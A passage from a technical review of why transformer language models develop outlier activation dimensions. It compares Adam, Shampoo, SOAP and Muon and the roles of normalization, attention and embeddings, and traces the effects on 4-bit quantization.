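
In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using six optimizers, including AdamW, Shampoo and SOAP. Shampoo had the highest max-median ratio of the six, contrary to what we would expect from equivariance. The ratio rose with the learning rate for every optimizer, as kurtosis did in the AdamW experiments.

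Two features of the study make the conflict less direct than it looks. The measurements come from the end of the network, where He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme outliers. The models also follow the OLMo2 design, which normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream. The normalization's gains scale each coordinate of that output separately, so the architecture gives the stored axes a special role whichever optimizer trains the weights. Training the same models with one gain shared across all coordinates, and measuring every layer, would show whether Shampoo itself is responsible.

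The study also weakens the link between outliers and accuracy loss at low precision. Vlassis and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters to the same loss, then reduced weights and layer inputs to 4 bits. Average accuracy on three tasks was 59.3 percent for Shampoo, 59.2 for AdamW and 46.2 for SOAP. Neither the max-median ratio nor kurtosis predicted these results, because both describe a single layer and don't measure how rounding errors build up across the network. SOAP's good 8-bit results in OPT-125m may therefore not carry over to larger models or fewer bits, and poor accuracy after rounding is not in itself evidence of outliers.

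### Necessary or sufficient?

In GPT-2 with a single gain and softmax-1, changing only the optimizer's axes removed the outliers, so Adam's use of the axes in which the weights are stored was necessary for the outliers to appear.

Strong outliers do not, in general, require Adam's rule to run in the standard basis. They formed under OrthoAdam when each coordinate had its own gain, and they survived in Llama2 with a single gain and ordinary softmax. The per-coordinate gains could explain the alignment in the first case, but the Llama2 result has no such obvious explanation unless the rotation was incomplete.

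Adam is also not enough on its own to produce extreme outliers. At its default settings, AdamW gave a kurtosis of only 3.6 in OPT-125m without the usual normalization, compared with 25.6 in the standard model. He and colleagues therefore attribute the extreme outliers of large language models to an interaction between normalization before each layer and separate step sizes for each parameter.

Training the Llama2 model with SOAP and ordinary softmax would help distinguish between these explanations. If its kurtosis fell to about 3, the problem would be OrthoAdam's fixed rotations. If it stayed near 170, some other part of the training must favour the stored coordinates.

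## Muon and outlier-safe pretraining

It is unclear why OrthoAdam failed in the small Llama2 model with ordinary softmax. Park, Lee and colleagues trained a larger Llama-style model with ordinary softmax and a different optimizer, Muon (*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, 2025). With Muon alone, the kurtosis of the model's activations was nearly as high as with Adam. It was almost exactly that of a Gaussian only when they also changed the normalization and the embeddings.

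### How Muon computes a step

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. For each weight matrix, it keeps a momentum matrix M, which is a running sum or average of past gradients, but no second moment. The singular value decomposition of M is UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions of length 1 and Σ contains the singular values. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, so it subtracts ηUVᵀ from the weights, where η is the learning rate. If M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, SGD with momentum moves 100 times as far along the first pair of directions as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

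Computing this decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, known as the Newton–Schulz iteration. The simplest version shrinks M until no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats

X ← 1.5 X − 0.5 XXᵀX.

Each repetition leaves U and V unchanged and turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Small values take longer to approach 1, so Muon uses a polynomial with coefficients tuned to raise them faster, and usually applies it about five times.

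Let P and Q be rotations of the matrix's output and input axes. Rotating the gradients rotates M, and Muon's step follows:

PMQᵀ = (PU) Σ (QV)ᵀ
(PU)(QV)ᵀ = P (UVᵀ) Qᵀ

The approximation has the same property, because XXᵀX also becomes P(XXᵀX)Qᵀ. Stopping after five repetitions makes the singular values slightly unequal but doesn't favour any axis.

The earlier one-token example, with inner vector h = (2, 1) and stream gradient δ = (3, −1, 0.1), shows how Muon differs from Adam. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, changes the layer's output by −η(3, −3, 3). Muon changes it by −η(2.12, −0.71, 0.07), which is parallel to δ, as in gradient descent.

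### The parameters that Adam still trains

Researchers normally use Muon only for the weight matrices inside the layers. In the language models in *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026), for example, AdamW trains the embeddings, output heads, biases and normalization parameters. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the embedding table alone holds about 31 percent of the weights.

The embeddings and gains are the parameters most directly tied to the stream's coordinates, because each embedding entry goes straight into one coordinate and each gain multiplies one. A typical Muon run therefore violates two premises of the symmetry argument. Rotating the stream can change the loss because the gains act per coordinate, and Adam's updates to the embeddings are not equivariant.

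Using Adam for the embeddings has practical advantages. Park and colleagues found that applying Muon to them slowed training by a further 6 percent, and Jordan and colleagues had reported better convergence with Adam.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues designed a training recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, to close both gaps. It has three parts:

- Muon trains the matrices inside the layers. It ran at 97.9 percent of Adam's speed and used a third less memory. Shampoo, which is also equivariant, ran at 75.5 percent of Adam's speed and needed about three times its memory.
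- Each normalization has a single gain γ and computes γx/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the stream vector. The researchers first tried a fixed scale, but a small one slowed early training and a scale of 1 made later training unstable.
- A learned square matrix, the embedding projection, stands between the embedding table and the stream, and another between the stream and the unembedding. Adam still trains the table, and the projection mixes any outliers that it creates there over all coordinates of the stream.

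The symmetry argument explains why a projection could be enough. If e is a token's entry in the table and P is the projection, the stream starts at Pe. Rotating the stream by R changes P to RP but leaves the table unchanged, so Adam's dependence on the table's axes does not break the stream's rotational symmetry. Muon's updates to P are equivariant, and P starts as an orthogonal matrix. If that matrix is a random rotation, all three premises of the argument hold for the stream.

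After training, the projections can merge with the adjacent embedding matrices, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

The main model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training took about 2 percent longer than with Adam. In runs on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (0 for a Gaussian) was 0.04 with the full recipe and 1,818.56 with Adam and the standard architecture. Excess kurtosis also stayed low throughout the 1-trillion-token run.

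The researchers then looked for massive activations, using a threshold of six standard deviations from the mean. The Adam model had them at delimiters and similar tokens, while the new model had none. But the new model's attention heads still concentrated on the first tokens, so attention sinks do not require massive activations.

This result makes it more likely that OrthoAdam failed in the Llama2 model because of its rotations, since the model here reached a kurtosis near the Gaussian value with ordinary softmax. The comparison is inexact because the two models differ in size and data, and only one has embedding projections.

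The size of the contrast with Adam may also depend on the training settings. Park and colleagues trained the Adam model with a peak learning rate of 0.005, five times the highest rate that He and colleagues used for a model of similar size, and held it at that peak for most of training. He and colleagues found that both choices increase kurtosis, so the Adam model's kurtosis might have been below 1,818 with a lower peak rate or less time at the peak. The model would probably still have had strong outliers, since other groups measured high values at lower rates.

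### How much Muon does alone

Park and colleagues tested parts of the recipe in models trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis and the average score on ten benchmarks, first at 16 bits and then with weights, activations and stored keys and values reduced to 4 bits. For the last column, they also rotated the inner vector of each MLP layer before rounding it.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | 4-bit score, MLP rotated |
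|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Muon, also for embeddings | 361 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Muon and one architectural change | 67 | 41.8 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Muon and the other architectural change | 703 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

Muon reduced kurtosis by only 13 percent in its usual form, which uses Adam for the embeddings, and by 80 percent when it was extended to the embeddings. A large share of the outliers in the usual form therefore depended on Adam's updates to the embeddings. The remaining kurtosis of 361 probably comes mainly from the per-coordinate gains, since they are the other known violation of the symmetry argument in that model.

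Adding either architectural change to Muon helped, but kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training only with the full recipe. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers forming in any part of the network spread to the rest.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also describes Muon alone as insufficient, but this is not independent evidence because it is based on the activation histograms from Park and colleagues. The survey also lists the recipe among training methods that can eliminate attention sinks, although sinks persisted in the original experiments.

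The ablation omits an important case, a model trained with Adam that has both the single gain and the embedding projections. The experiments therefore show that Muon is not sufficient in a standard architecture, but they do not show that it is necessary in the modified one. The best available substitute is the GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, a single gain and softmax-1, which had a kurtosis of 140. That model had no embedding projection, but outliers would be likely even with one, because Adam would also favour the stored axes in the matrices inside the layers.

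Muon has a benefit that appears in the 4-bit scores but not in kurtosis. Rotating the MLP's inner vector raised the usual Muon model's score from 29.0 to 38.4, higher than the full recipe scored without that rotation, but barely changed the Adam model's score. The rotation does not alter the residual stream, so most of the Muon model's accuracy loss must have come from inside the MLP layers, and the outliers behind its kurtosis of 1,575 did comparatively little harm.

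One possible reason is that a few extreme values at special tokens can raise kurtosis as much as large values at every token, but they affect far fewer tokens when the activations are rounded. Measuring kurtosis separately for the first token and later tokens, as Kaul and colleagues did, would show whether this happened.

### What the 4-bit scores show

After training on 1 trillion tokens, the full recipe scored an average of 35.7 at 4 bits, compared with 26.5 for Adam. Twelve open models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so scores this low are close to guessing.

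At full precision, however, the Adam model scored higher, with 45.9 against 44.4 for the model trained with the new recipe. Reducing the precision lowered the new model's score by 8.7 points and the Adam model's by 19.4. Even the new model did much worse on harder tasks at reduced precision. Its score fell from 10.5 to 0.5 on school mathematics problems and from 22.4 to 7.8 on trivia questions.

Rotating a finished model recovers most of what Adam's outliers cost. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at 4 bits.

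| Conversion method | Adam | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

QuaRot uses fixed rotations and SpinQuant learns them. Both can rotate the residual stream without changing what the full-precision model computes, so the large improvement suggests that the Adam model loses accuracy under quantization mainly because its large values are concentrated in a few coordinates. The rotations also act on other parts of the network, so the residual stream may not account for all of the gain.

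### A contrary result

Vlassis and colleagues also compared Muon with AdamW at 4 bits and found nearly the opposite. Muon consistently had the lowest max-median ratio of their six optimizers, as one would hope from an equivariant method, but its models lost far more accuracy at larger sizes. The table gives average accuracy on three tasks after conversion. Models of the same size had the same loss before conversion.

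| Parameters | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.2 | 41.9 |
| 350 million | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| 760 million | 59.2 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 62.5 | 47.8 |

At full precision, Muon was the better optimizer at 1.5 billion parameters, with an accuracy of 69.2 percent compared with 67.9 for AdamW.

The most important difference between the two studies is how well the Adam-trained models performed when quantized to 4 bits. Park and colleagues' model dropped to chance-level accuracy, while Vlassis and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model remained useful. The second model has extra normalization on queries, keys and layer outputs, which may have limited Adam's outliers. It was also trained on only 30 billion tokens. If outliers are mild, removing them gains little, and other sources of error can determine the result.

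Vlassis and colleagues studied those sources by dividing the error after each layer into the error inherited from earlier layers, the error added by the layer's own rounding, and an interaction between the two. A network can add little error in each layer and still perform badly if later layers amplify that error.

The two studies are therefore consistent about alignment, since Muon had lower values than Adam on the chosen measure of outliers in both. Their results differ on whether lower values make a model more accurate at 4 bits, which seems to depend on the architecture and on how strong Adam's outliers are.

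### Limiting the size of activations

Muon controls the singular values of each update, but the weights can still grow. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Spectral Sphere Optimizer, which also fixes the largest singular value of each hidden weight matrix at c√(d_out/d_in), where d_out and d_in are the lengths of the output and input and c is a chosen constant. An input with a root mean square of 1 then gives an output with a root mean square of at most c.

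They compared the optimizers in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. With AdamW, the largest attention activations and the typical size of MLP activations grew to about 100 times what they were with Muon and the new optimizer. The two matrix-based optimizers also needed 12 and 19 percent fewer steps to reach AdamW's final loss, even at the learning rate that worked best for AdamW.

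However, Xie and colleagues report that the residual stream remained the main source of outliers. A limit on singular values restricts the length of a layer's output but not its direction, so in a stream of 2,048 coordinates, a vector with a root mean square of 1 could still have all its length in one coordinate, with a value of about 45.

The rest of the recipe could still favour single coordinates. The model has standard RMSNorm layers, and MuonSphere, a variant that needs less compute, updates the embeddings with a sign-based rule similar to Adam's. Xie and colleagues tried scaling the input embedding updates column by column, but this hurt performance. Lau and Su found that a similar rule, which gives every token's update the same length, lowered the loss in their models, so the best way to update embeddings is still unclear.

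*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that activations had a higher effective rank with Muon than with Adam across layers. Effective rank is high when many directions carry similar amounts of activity, so the result suggests that Muon leaves less activity in a few strong directions that could become outliers. Effective rank can't detect whether those directions align with the coordinate axes, because it is the same in every rotated basis.

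### Larger models and newer variants

Variants of Muon have trained much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has about 1 trillion parameters. Xie and colleagues cite the Kimi team's report that attention scores could still grow out of control during training with Muon. Attention scores do not change when the residual stream rotates, so this is a problem of size rather than alignment with the basis. Kimi K2's weights are public, so researchers can measure the kurtosis of its residual stream. If its training used per-coordinate gains and Adam for the embeddings, the results at 1.4 billion parameters suggest that the stream has outliers.

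Some newer versions of Muon bring back separate step sizes. Ruan and colleagues describe NorMuon, which adds a learning rate for each neuron and normalizes the update row by row, and AdaMuon, which adapts individual entries. NorMuon's update remains equivariant for matrices that read from the stream, because each row belongs to a neuron inside the layer and rotating the stream does not change the row's length. In a matrix that writes to the stream, however, each row belongs to one stream coordinate, so scaling the rows separately gives each coordinate its own step size.

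NorMuon could therefore produce alignment even if every other parameter met the conditions of the symmetry argument. Scaling the columns of writing matrices, which correspond to inner neurons, would avoid this. Comparing the two versions would be a good test of whether outliers can arise from a separate step size for each coordinate, without Adam's separate step size for each weight.

### Changing the optimizer after pretraining

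Most open models were trained with Adam, so it would be useful to know whether further training with another optimizer removes their outliers. Diego Caples has conjectured that a privileged basis, once established, would persist under SGD. This fits the symmetry argument, since SGD favours no axes but also has no tendency to undo an existing alignment with them.

Rotating the whole model once would immediately spread the outliers across coordinates. If the model has only a single gain per normalization layer, or the researchers fold its per-coordinate gains into the weights before rotating, a rotation-equivariant optimizer should not realign the outliers with individual coordinates in later training.

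*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* provides indirect evidence that the coordinates with the largest activations are determined early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates with the largest activations at the end of training were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In two other runs with different random seeds, the largest activations were in entirely different coordinates. A late change of optimizer would therefore come long after these coordinates were determined.

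When the researchers suppressed the largest activation in a smaller model and continued training, it grew back with or without weight decay. This suggests that outliers can be persistent, but those runs kept the same optimizer. The study also found that the raw gradients on such coordinates were much weaker than weight decay, so SGD with the same weight decay might not have rebuilt the activation.

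In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) studied how well models perform after a switch of optimizer. They trained two 561-million-parameter language models, one with each optimizer, and then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table gives the final perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
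|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon with LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam with LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights were trainable, each model did best with the optimizer used for its pretraining. Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, also did better with Adam when Qu and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics, reaching 61.7 percent accuracy compared with 57.4 percent with Muon. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights, the two optimizers were almost equal at 59.6 percent. The best learning rate was also lower after switching optimizers, which suggests that large steps with the new optimizer damage what the model has learned.

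To explain the mismatch, Qu and colleagues compared Muon with sign descent on the simple problem of finding weights w for which w·x equals a target y. Starting from zero with steps that gradually shrink, sign descent reaches y sign(x)/Σ|xᵢ|, while Muon reaches yx/‖x‖². For x = (3, 1) and y = 1, these are (0.25, 0.25) and (0.3, 0.1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the sign descent solution to (0.33, 0), measured in the original axes, but leaves Muon's solution unchanged. All of these weights fit the target exactly. With a sign-based method, the final weights, as well as the path to them, can therefore depend on the axes in which the weights are stored.

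The performance results are consistent with weights retaining a structure specific to their first optimizer. They do not show whether outlier dimensions survive, because two models with the same perplexity can have very different kurtosis. Measuring kurtosis in these models before and after fine-tuning would test this directly, although large coordinates might need a much longer run to shrink.

Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon and LoRA made it more robust to 4-bit conversion on six of eight benchmarks. They withdrew this finding in a later correction because the training software had replaced the chosen optimizer with AdamW in both groups, so the experiment never compared Muon with Adam.

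## The part played by normalization, attention and the task

Several groups kept Adam and removed most of the outliers by changing the architecture. Their results are the main evidence that Adam is not the sole cause of outliers.

### Removing normalization while keeping AdamW

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model that had no per-coordinate gains but still normalized the stream. Bobby He and colleagues removed the normalization layers altogether. This usually harms training, partly because of entropy collapse, in which attention scores grow so large that each position attends to a single token. In a model with 320 million parameters, removing the layers and scaling down each remaining layer's output raised perplexity from 16.2 to 17.4 at a learning rate low enough for stable training.

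Their alternative, the Outlier Protected block, updates the stream x in two steps:

- x ← x + β Attention(x)
- x ← x + β MLP(αx)

The factor β is below 1, on the order of 1/√depth, so the sum of many layer outputs doesn't grow too quickly. The factor α keeps the MLP's inner values at a suitable size. Each attention head normalizes its queries and keys (QK-Norm) to prevent entropy collapse. Queries and keys are internal to the head, so nothing normalizes the residual stream itself.

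Models with the new block learned as well as standard models. With AdamW, the two reached perplexities of 18.9 and 19.1 at 100 million parameters, and both reached 13.9 at 1.2 billion. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers peaked above 600 in the standard model and below 10 with the new block, while the loss was about the same. Those runs covered only 6 billion tokens, but when a 1.2-billion-parameter model was trained on 90 billion tokens, kurtosis was still at least ten times lower with the new block throughout training.

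Adam alone is therefore not enough to produce extreme outliers. The new block also scales down layer outputs and adds QK-Norm, so the comparison doesn't show that normalization causes them.

### Outliers and the similarity of tokens

To explain the result, He and colleagues used signal propagation, the study of how similar the vectors of different tokens become as they pass through a network. The extreme case is rank collapse, in which all tokens have the same vector. The layer with the worst outliers in their standard 1.2-billion-parameter model came close to rank collapse. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000, the average correlation between its token vectors peaked above 0.8, and the two rose and fell together during training.

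The identity applied to SOAP links token similarity to kurtosis. When tokens are similar, the sum of squared dot products between them is large, so either the kurtosis or the correlations between coordinates must also be large. If ρ is the root-mean-square correlation between token vectors, the kurtosis of a stream with d coordinates can't exceed about dρ². It reaches this limit only if all the shared activity lies along single coordinates. After a random rotation, the kurtosis would be about 1 + 2ρ², which is at most 3.

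He and colleagues also built their block in stages in a 130-million-parameter model with 768 coordinates, training each version three times with AdamW. The table gives the peak kurtosis and peak correlation at one point early in the network. The last two columns are derived from the first two and are not in the paper. They are approximate because the two peaks may occur at different training steps.

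| Version | Kurtosis | ρ | Ceiling, 768ρ² | Kurtosis as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 132 | 0.72 | 398 | 33% |
| Layer outputs scaled down | 46 | 0.47 | 170 | 27% |
| QK-Norm added | 13 | 0.24 | 44 | 29% |
| Normalization before the MLP removed | 12 | 0.29 | 65 | 18% |
| Outlier Protected block | 4.3 | 0.17 | 22 | 19% |

Scaling down the outputs and adding QK-Norm cut the kurtosis by 90 percent with every original normalization layer still in place. Removing those layers lowered it further, from 13 to 4.3. Normalization therefore contributes to the kurtosis, but much of the reduction from the block comes from its other changes.

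The architecture mainly changed how similar the tokens were. From the table's first row to its last, the ceiling fell 18-fold, while the kurtosis as a share of that ceiling fell by less than half. The share varied more across all eight versions that He and colleagues tested, including those the table omits, ranging from 11 to 61 percent. The highest value came from a version whose kurtosis varied greatly between runs.

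Even the Outlier Protected block has some alignment with the stored axes, since its kurtosis is higher than the value of about 1.06 that a random rotation would give at its level of correlation. Adam still seems to favour single coordinates in this model, but there is less shared activity to align.

### How attention contributes

Attention can make tokens more alike. If a head attends only to the first token from every position, it adds the same vector to each position. Softmax encourages this because it makes every head attend somewhere. The survey by Su and colleagues describes this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks.

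The first token is usually the attention sink because all later tokens can attend to it. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, the fifth token became the sink.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced how such tokens acquire massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text and turn it towards a direction s. One or two MLP layers then respond strongly to s. In LLaMA2-7B, such a layer's output at an affected coordinate is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized stream vector and λ is a large constant. Nearly the same s triggers all the affected coordinates, so they become large together. In seven open models, at least 98 percent of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

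Sun and colleagues also varied the architecture of their 7-billion-parameter model. Replacing the MLP layers with linear or attention layers cut the largest activation from 3,818 to below 700 but raised perplexity. Gates that reduce a head's output according to the current token nearly eliminated massive activations at little cost. Changes to normalization also had large effects:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
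|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Also applied to layer outputs | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Applied to layer outputs, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |

Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization layer with the function γ tanh(αx) + b, which acts on every coordinate separately. This gives the architecture a privileged basis in the same way as a ReLU, yet it reduced massive activations. All these models used AdamW, so the size of massive activations depends heavily on the architecture even when the optimizer is the same.

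### Language and images

The task also matters. He and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them like tokens, to classify ImageNet photographs. With LayerNorm and AdamW, the model's average kurtosis across layers peaked at about 20, then fell sharply. The Outlier Protected version peaked at only about 4.5, but the LayerNorm model had lower kurtosis by the end of training.

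Among the language models, OPT-125m is a close match for the vision model. It has the same number of layers and coordinates, and it was first trained at almost the same peak learning rate, 0.0004 compared with 0.000375 for the vision model. Its kurtosis was 25.6 at the end of training, and 46.7 when trained without dropout. The main difference is therefore that the language model kept its outliers while the vision model lost them.

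AdamW and the basic transformer design can't explain this difference, because both models share them. Language has very uneven token frequencies. A language model's first token is also the only one that every position can attend to, whereas in an ordinary vision transformer every position can attend to every patch. Either feature could make token vectors more similar, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects from those of differences in training length and batch size. More training might also strengthen outliers in vision models. *S2D* found larger extreme values in more extensively trained image encoders, although it measured them inside MLP layers, not the residual stream.

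### Outlier-driven rescaling

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (January 2026), Qiu, Huang and colleagues on the Qwen team at Alibaba argue that models use outlier coordinates to control the size of the other coordinates after normalization. They call an outlier dimension a residual sink, by analogy with an attention sink. A large coordinate shrinks all other coordinates in RMSNorm, just as a large attention score shrinks the softmax weights of all other tokens.

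Suppose a stream has 1,024 coordinates with a typical size of 1. Its root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm leaves the values unchanged. If one coordinate rises to 60, the root mean square becomes 2.12, and RMSNorm shrinks every other value to 0.47 of its former size. The outlier is still 28 after normalization, but a gain of 0.004 on that coordinate reduces it to 0.11.

Qiu and colleagues found such a gain in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. Coordinate 304 was large at nearly every token, and its gain was far from 1 in every layer, falling as low as 0.004. Most other gains were close to 1. The model makes the coordinate very large and then almost removes it immediately after normalization, which suggests that the coordinate matters mainly through its effect on the other coordinates.

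They also derive a bound on this effect. Let r be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector, and let its gain be at most ε times the largest gain, g. The root mean square of the normalized output is then at most

g √(1 − r² + ε²r²).

The outlier accounts for a fraction r² of the squared length, which leaves 1 − r² for the other coordinates. The small gain nearly removes the outlier's contribution. In the example above, r is 0.88 and the bound is 0.47g.

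A constant outlier preserves information about the size of the other values, whereas smaller gains would only shrink everything by a fixed factor. If the ordinary values in the example double from 1 to 2, RMSNorm without an outlier gives 1 in both cases. With the outlier at 60, it gives 0.47 and 0.73, so the next layer can distinguish a weak signal from a strong one. This is one possible use of the outlier, but Qiu and colleagues leave open why training benefits from rescaling.

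### Testing the rescaling account

They tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. If outliers serve only to rescale, removing them should do harm, but giving the model another way to rescale should make them unnecessary. They tried two alternatives:

- PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale before RMSNorm. If a scale is 7, a stream value of 9 has the same effect as a value of 63 in an ordinary model.
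- GatedNorm multiplies each coordinate after RMSNorm by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalized vector. The model can then reduce any value directly.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Stream clipped at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
| Stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
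| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With Adam still as the optimizer, GatedNorm reduced the largest activation by 85 percent compared with gated attention alone, and slightly improved the loss. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model with GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the model no longer strongly suppressed any coordinate after normalization, as the account predicts. With PreAffine, outliers grew during the first 10 percent of training and then shrank, perhaps because the learned scales needed time to take over the outliers' role.

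GatedNorm also raised that model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. After conversion to 4 bits, the model scored 50.9 without GatedNorm and 53.4 with it. PreAffine lost more accuracy in the conversion than the baseline did, which makes sense because it still creates large values inside the normalization.

These results don't show that models need outliers. In a model with gated attention, clipping every value at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, and Qiu and colleagues report only one loss for each version. Clipping did much more harm to an ungated model, but there it also removes the massive activations that attention sinks depend on.

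The large penalty for Dynamic Tanh is also uncertain, since Sun and colleagues found no penalty in a larger model. Learning rates may explain the different results. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a peak rate of 0.0043, but Dynamic Tanh converged only at 0.0005, so their two models differed in learning rate as well as normalization. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both models.

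Some changes to attention eliminate massive activations but not outlier dimensions. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gives each head a learned alternative to attending to real tokens, and it has outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced softmax attention with linear attention. The two can still share a coordinate, unlike in the LLaMA2 models described earlier. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first token.

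### Artifact or function?

Kaul and colleagues argue the opposite, that outliers are a by-product of the optimizer and don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Their best evidence is that models without outliers perform equally well. At 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam with softmax-1 reached a perplexity of 16.3, compared with 16.4 for Adam with ordinary softmax.

*S2D* also calls outliers an artifact of AdamW, but its evidence is weaker. It compares existing image encoders and includes no model pretrained with a different optimizer. Large outliers remained after fine-tuning SigLIP2 with Muon, but this experiment can't show whether pretraining with Muon would have prevented them.

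The two views conflict less than they seem to, because RMSNorm with a single gain scales the stream vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length. A shared component of length 60 shrinks the rest of the vector by the same factor whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, at about 1.9 each. A model could therefore use a large component for rescaling and still have no outlier dimension.

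### Size and alignment

Normalization, attention and the task may largely explain why the residual stream has a large component common to many tokens. Adam may largely explain why that component lies along a coordinate, and so appears as an outlier dimension.

SOAP provides good evidence for this distinction. In He and colleagues' models, it lowered kurtosis even though token vectors were more alike than with AdamW, so the shared activity remained but was spread over many coordinates.

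The OPT-125m results fit the same pattern. SOAP lowered kurtosis by a factor of 12 in the standard model and 10 in the Outlier Protected version. Changing the architecture lowered it by a factor of about 5 with AdamW and 4 with SOAP. The effects of the two changes therefore nearly multiply, as we would expect if one mainly reduces the shared activity and the other mainly reduces its alignment.

A rough calculation from Kaul and colleagues' ablation shows that the stream vector was both shorter and more evenly spread across coordinates with OrthoAdam than with Adam. The Adam-trained model had a kurtosis of 140 and a largest activation of 432, which implies a vector length of about 660 if one of the 768 coordinates accounts for nearly all of the kurtosis. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis was 3.0 and the largest activation 43.5, which implies a length of about 360. The largest activation fell by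 90 percent but the length by only about 45 percent, so most of the reduction in the largest activation came from spreading the activity out. The lengths are approximate because the reported figures are averages over layers and tokens.

Massive activations show a similar separation. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that large activations help training by damping the gradients that accumulate at a sink token from all the positions that attend to it. The damping depends only on the token's root mean square, not on which coordinates are large.

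*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes an experiment on a 51-million-parameter model that enlarged either a token's largest coordinate alone or its top 16 together, raising the token's root mean square equally in both cases. Further training removed 73 percent of the excess in the first case and 71 percent in the second. In Pythia-410m, the share of the sink token's squared length in its top three coordinates rose from 55 to 99 percent between steps 16,000 and 143,000, while its total length peaked and then declined. A vector can therefore become more concentrated in a few coordinates even as it gets shorter.

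### What the distinction leaves unexplained

Adam affects the stream's length as well as its alignment with the basis. By the same rough calculation, the stream in Kaul and colleagues' model trained with plain SGD had a length of about 110, less than a third of the length with OrthoAdam. Guo and colleagues found that the start token's vector became extremely long with Adam but not with SGD. Both results suggest that scaling the gradient makes strong directions grow, whichever axes the optimizer uses.

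Architecture may also affect alignment. A per-coordinate gain can suppress a large component without weakening the rest of the stream only if that component lies along a coordinate. Aligning the rescaling component with a coordinate therefore has a functional advantage, which could help explain why OrthoAdam failed in models with such gains. Per-coordinate gains can't be the whole explanation, because Adam produces aligned outliers without them, and OrthoAdam also failed in a Llama2 model that had only single gains shared across coordinates.

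SOAP lowered kurtosis by only 42 percent in the version of OPT-125m with gated attention. If SOAP removed alignment regardless of architecture, it should have lowered kurtosis by a similar factor in all three versions.

Not every persistent direction lies along the outlier coordinates. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes a direction that persists between layers in the residual stream and influences when MLP gates open. The 20 largest outlier coordinates held 10 to 23 percent of its squared length, compared with 0.8 percent for an evenly spread direction. The overlap is well above chance, but most of the direction lies elsewhere. An explanation based on Adam would have to account for why some shared directions end up along an outlier coordinate and others don't.

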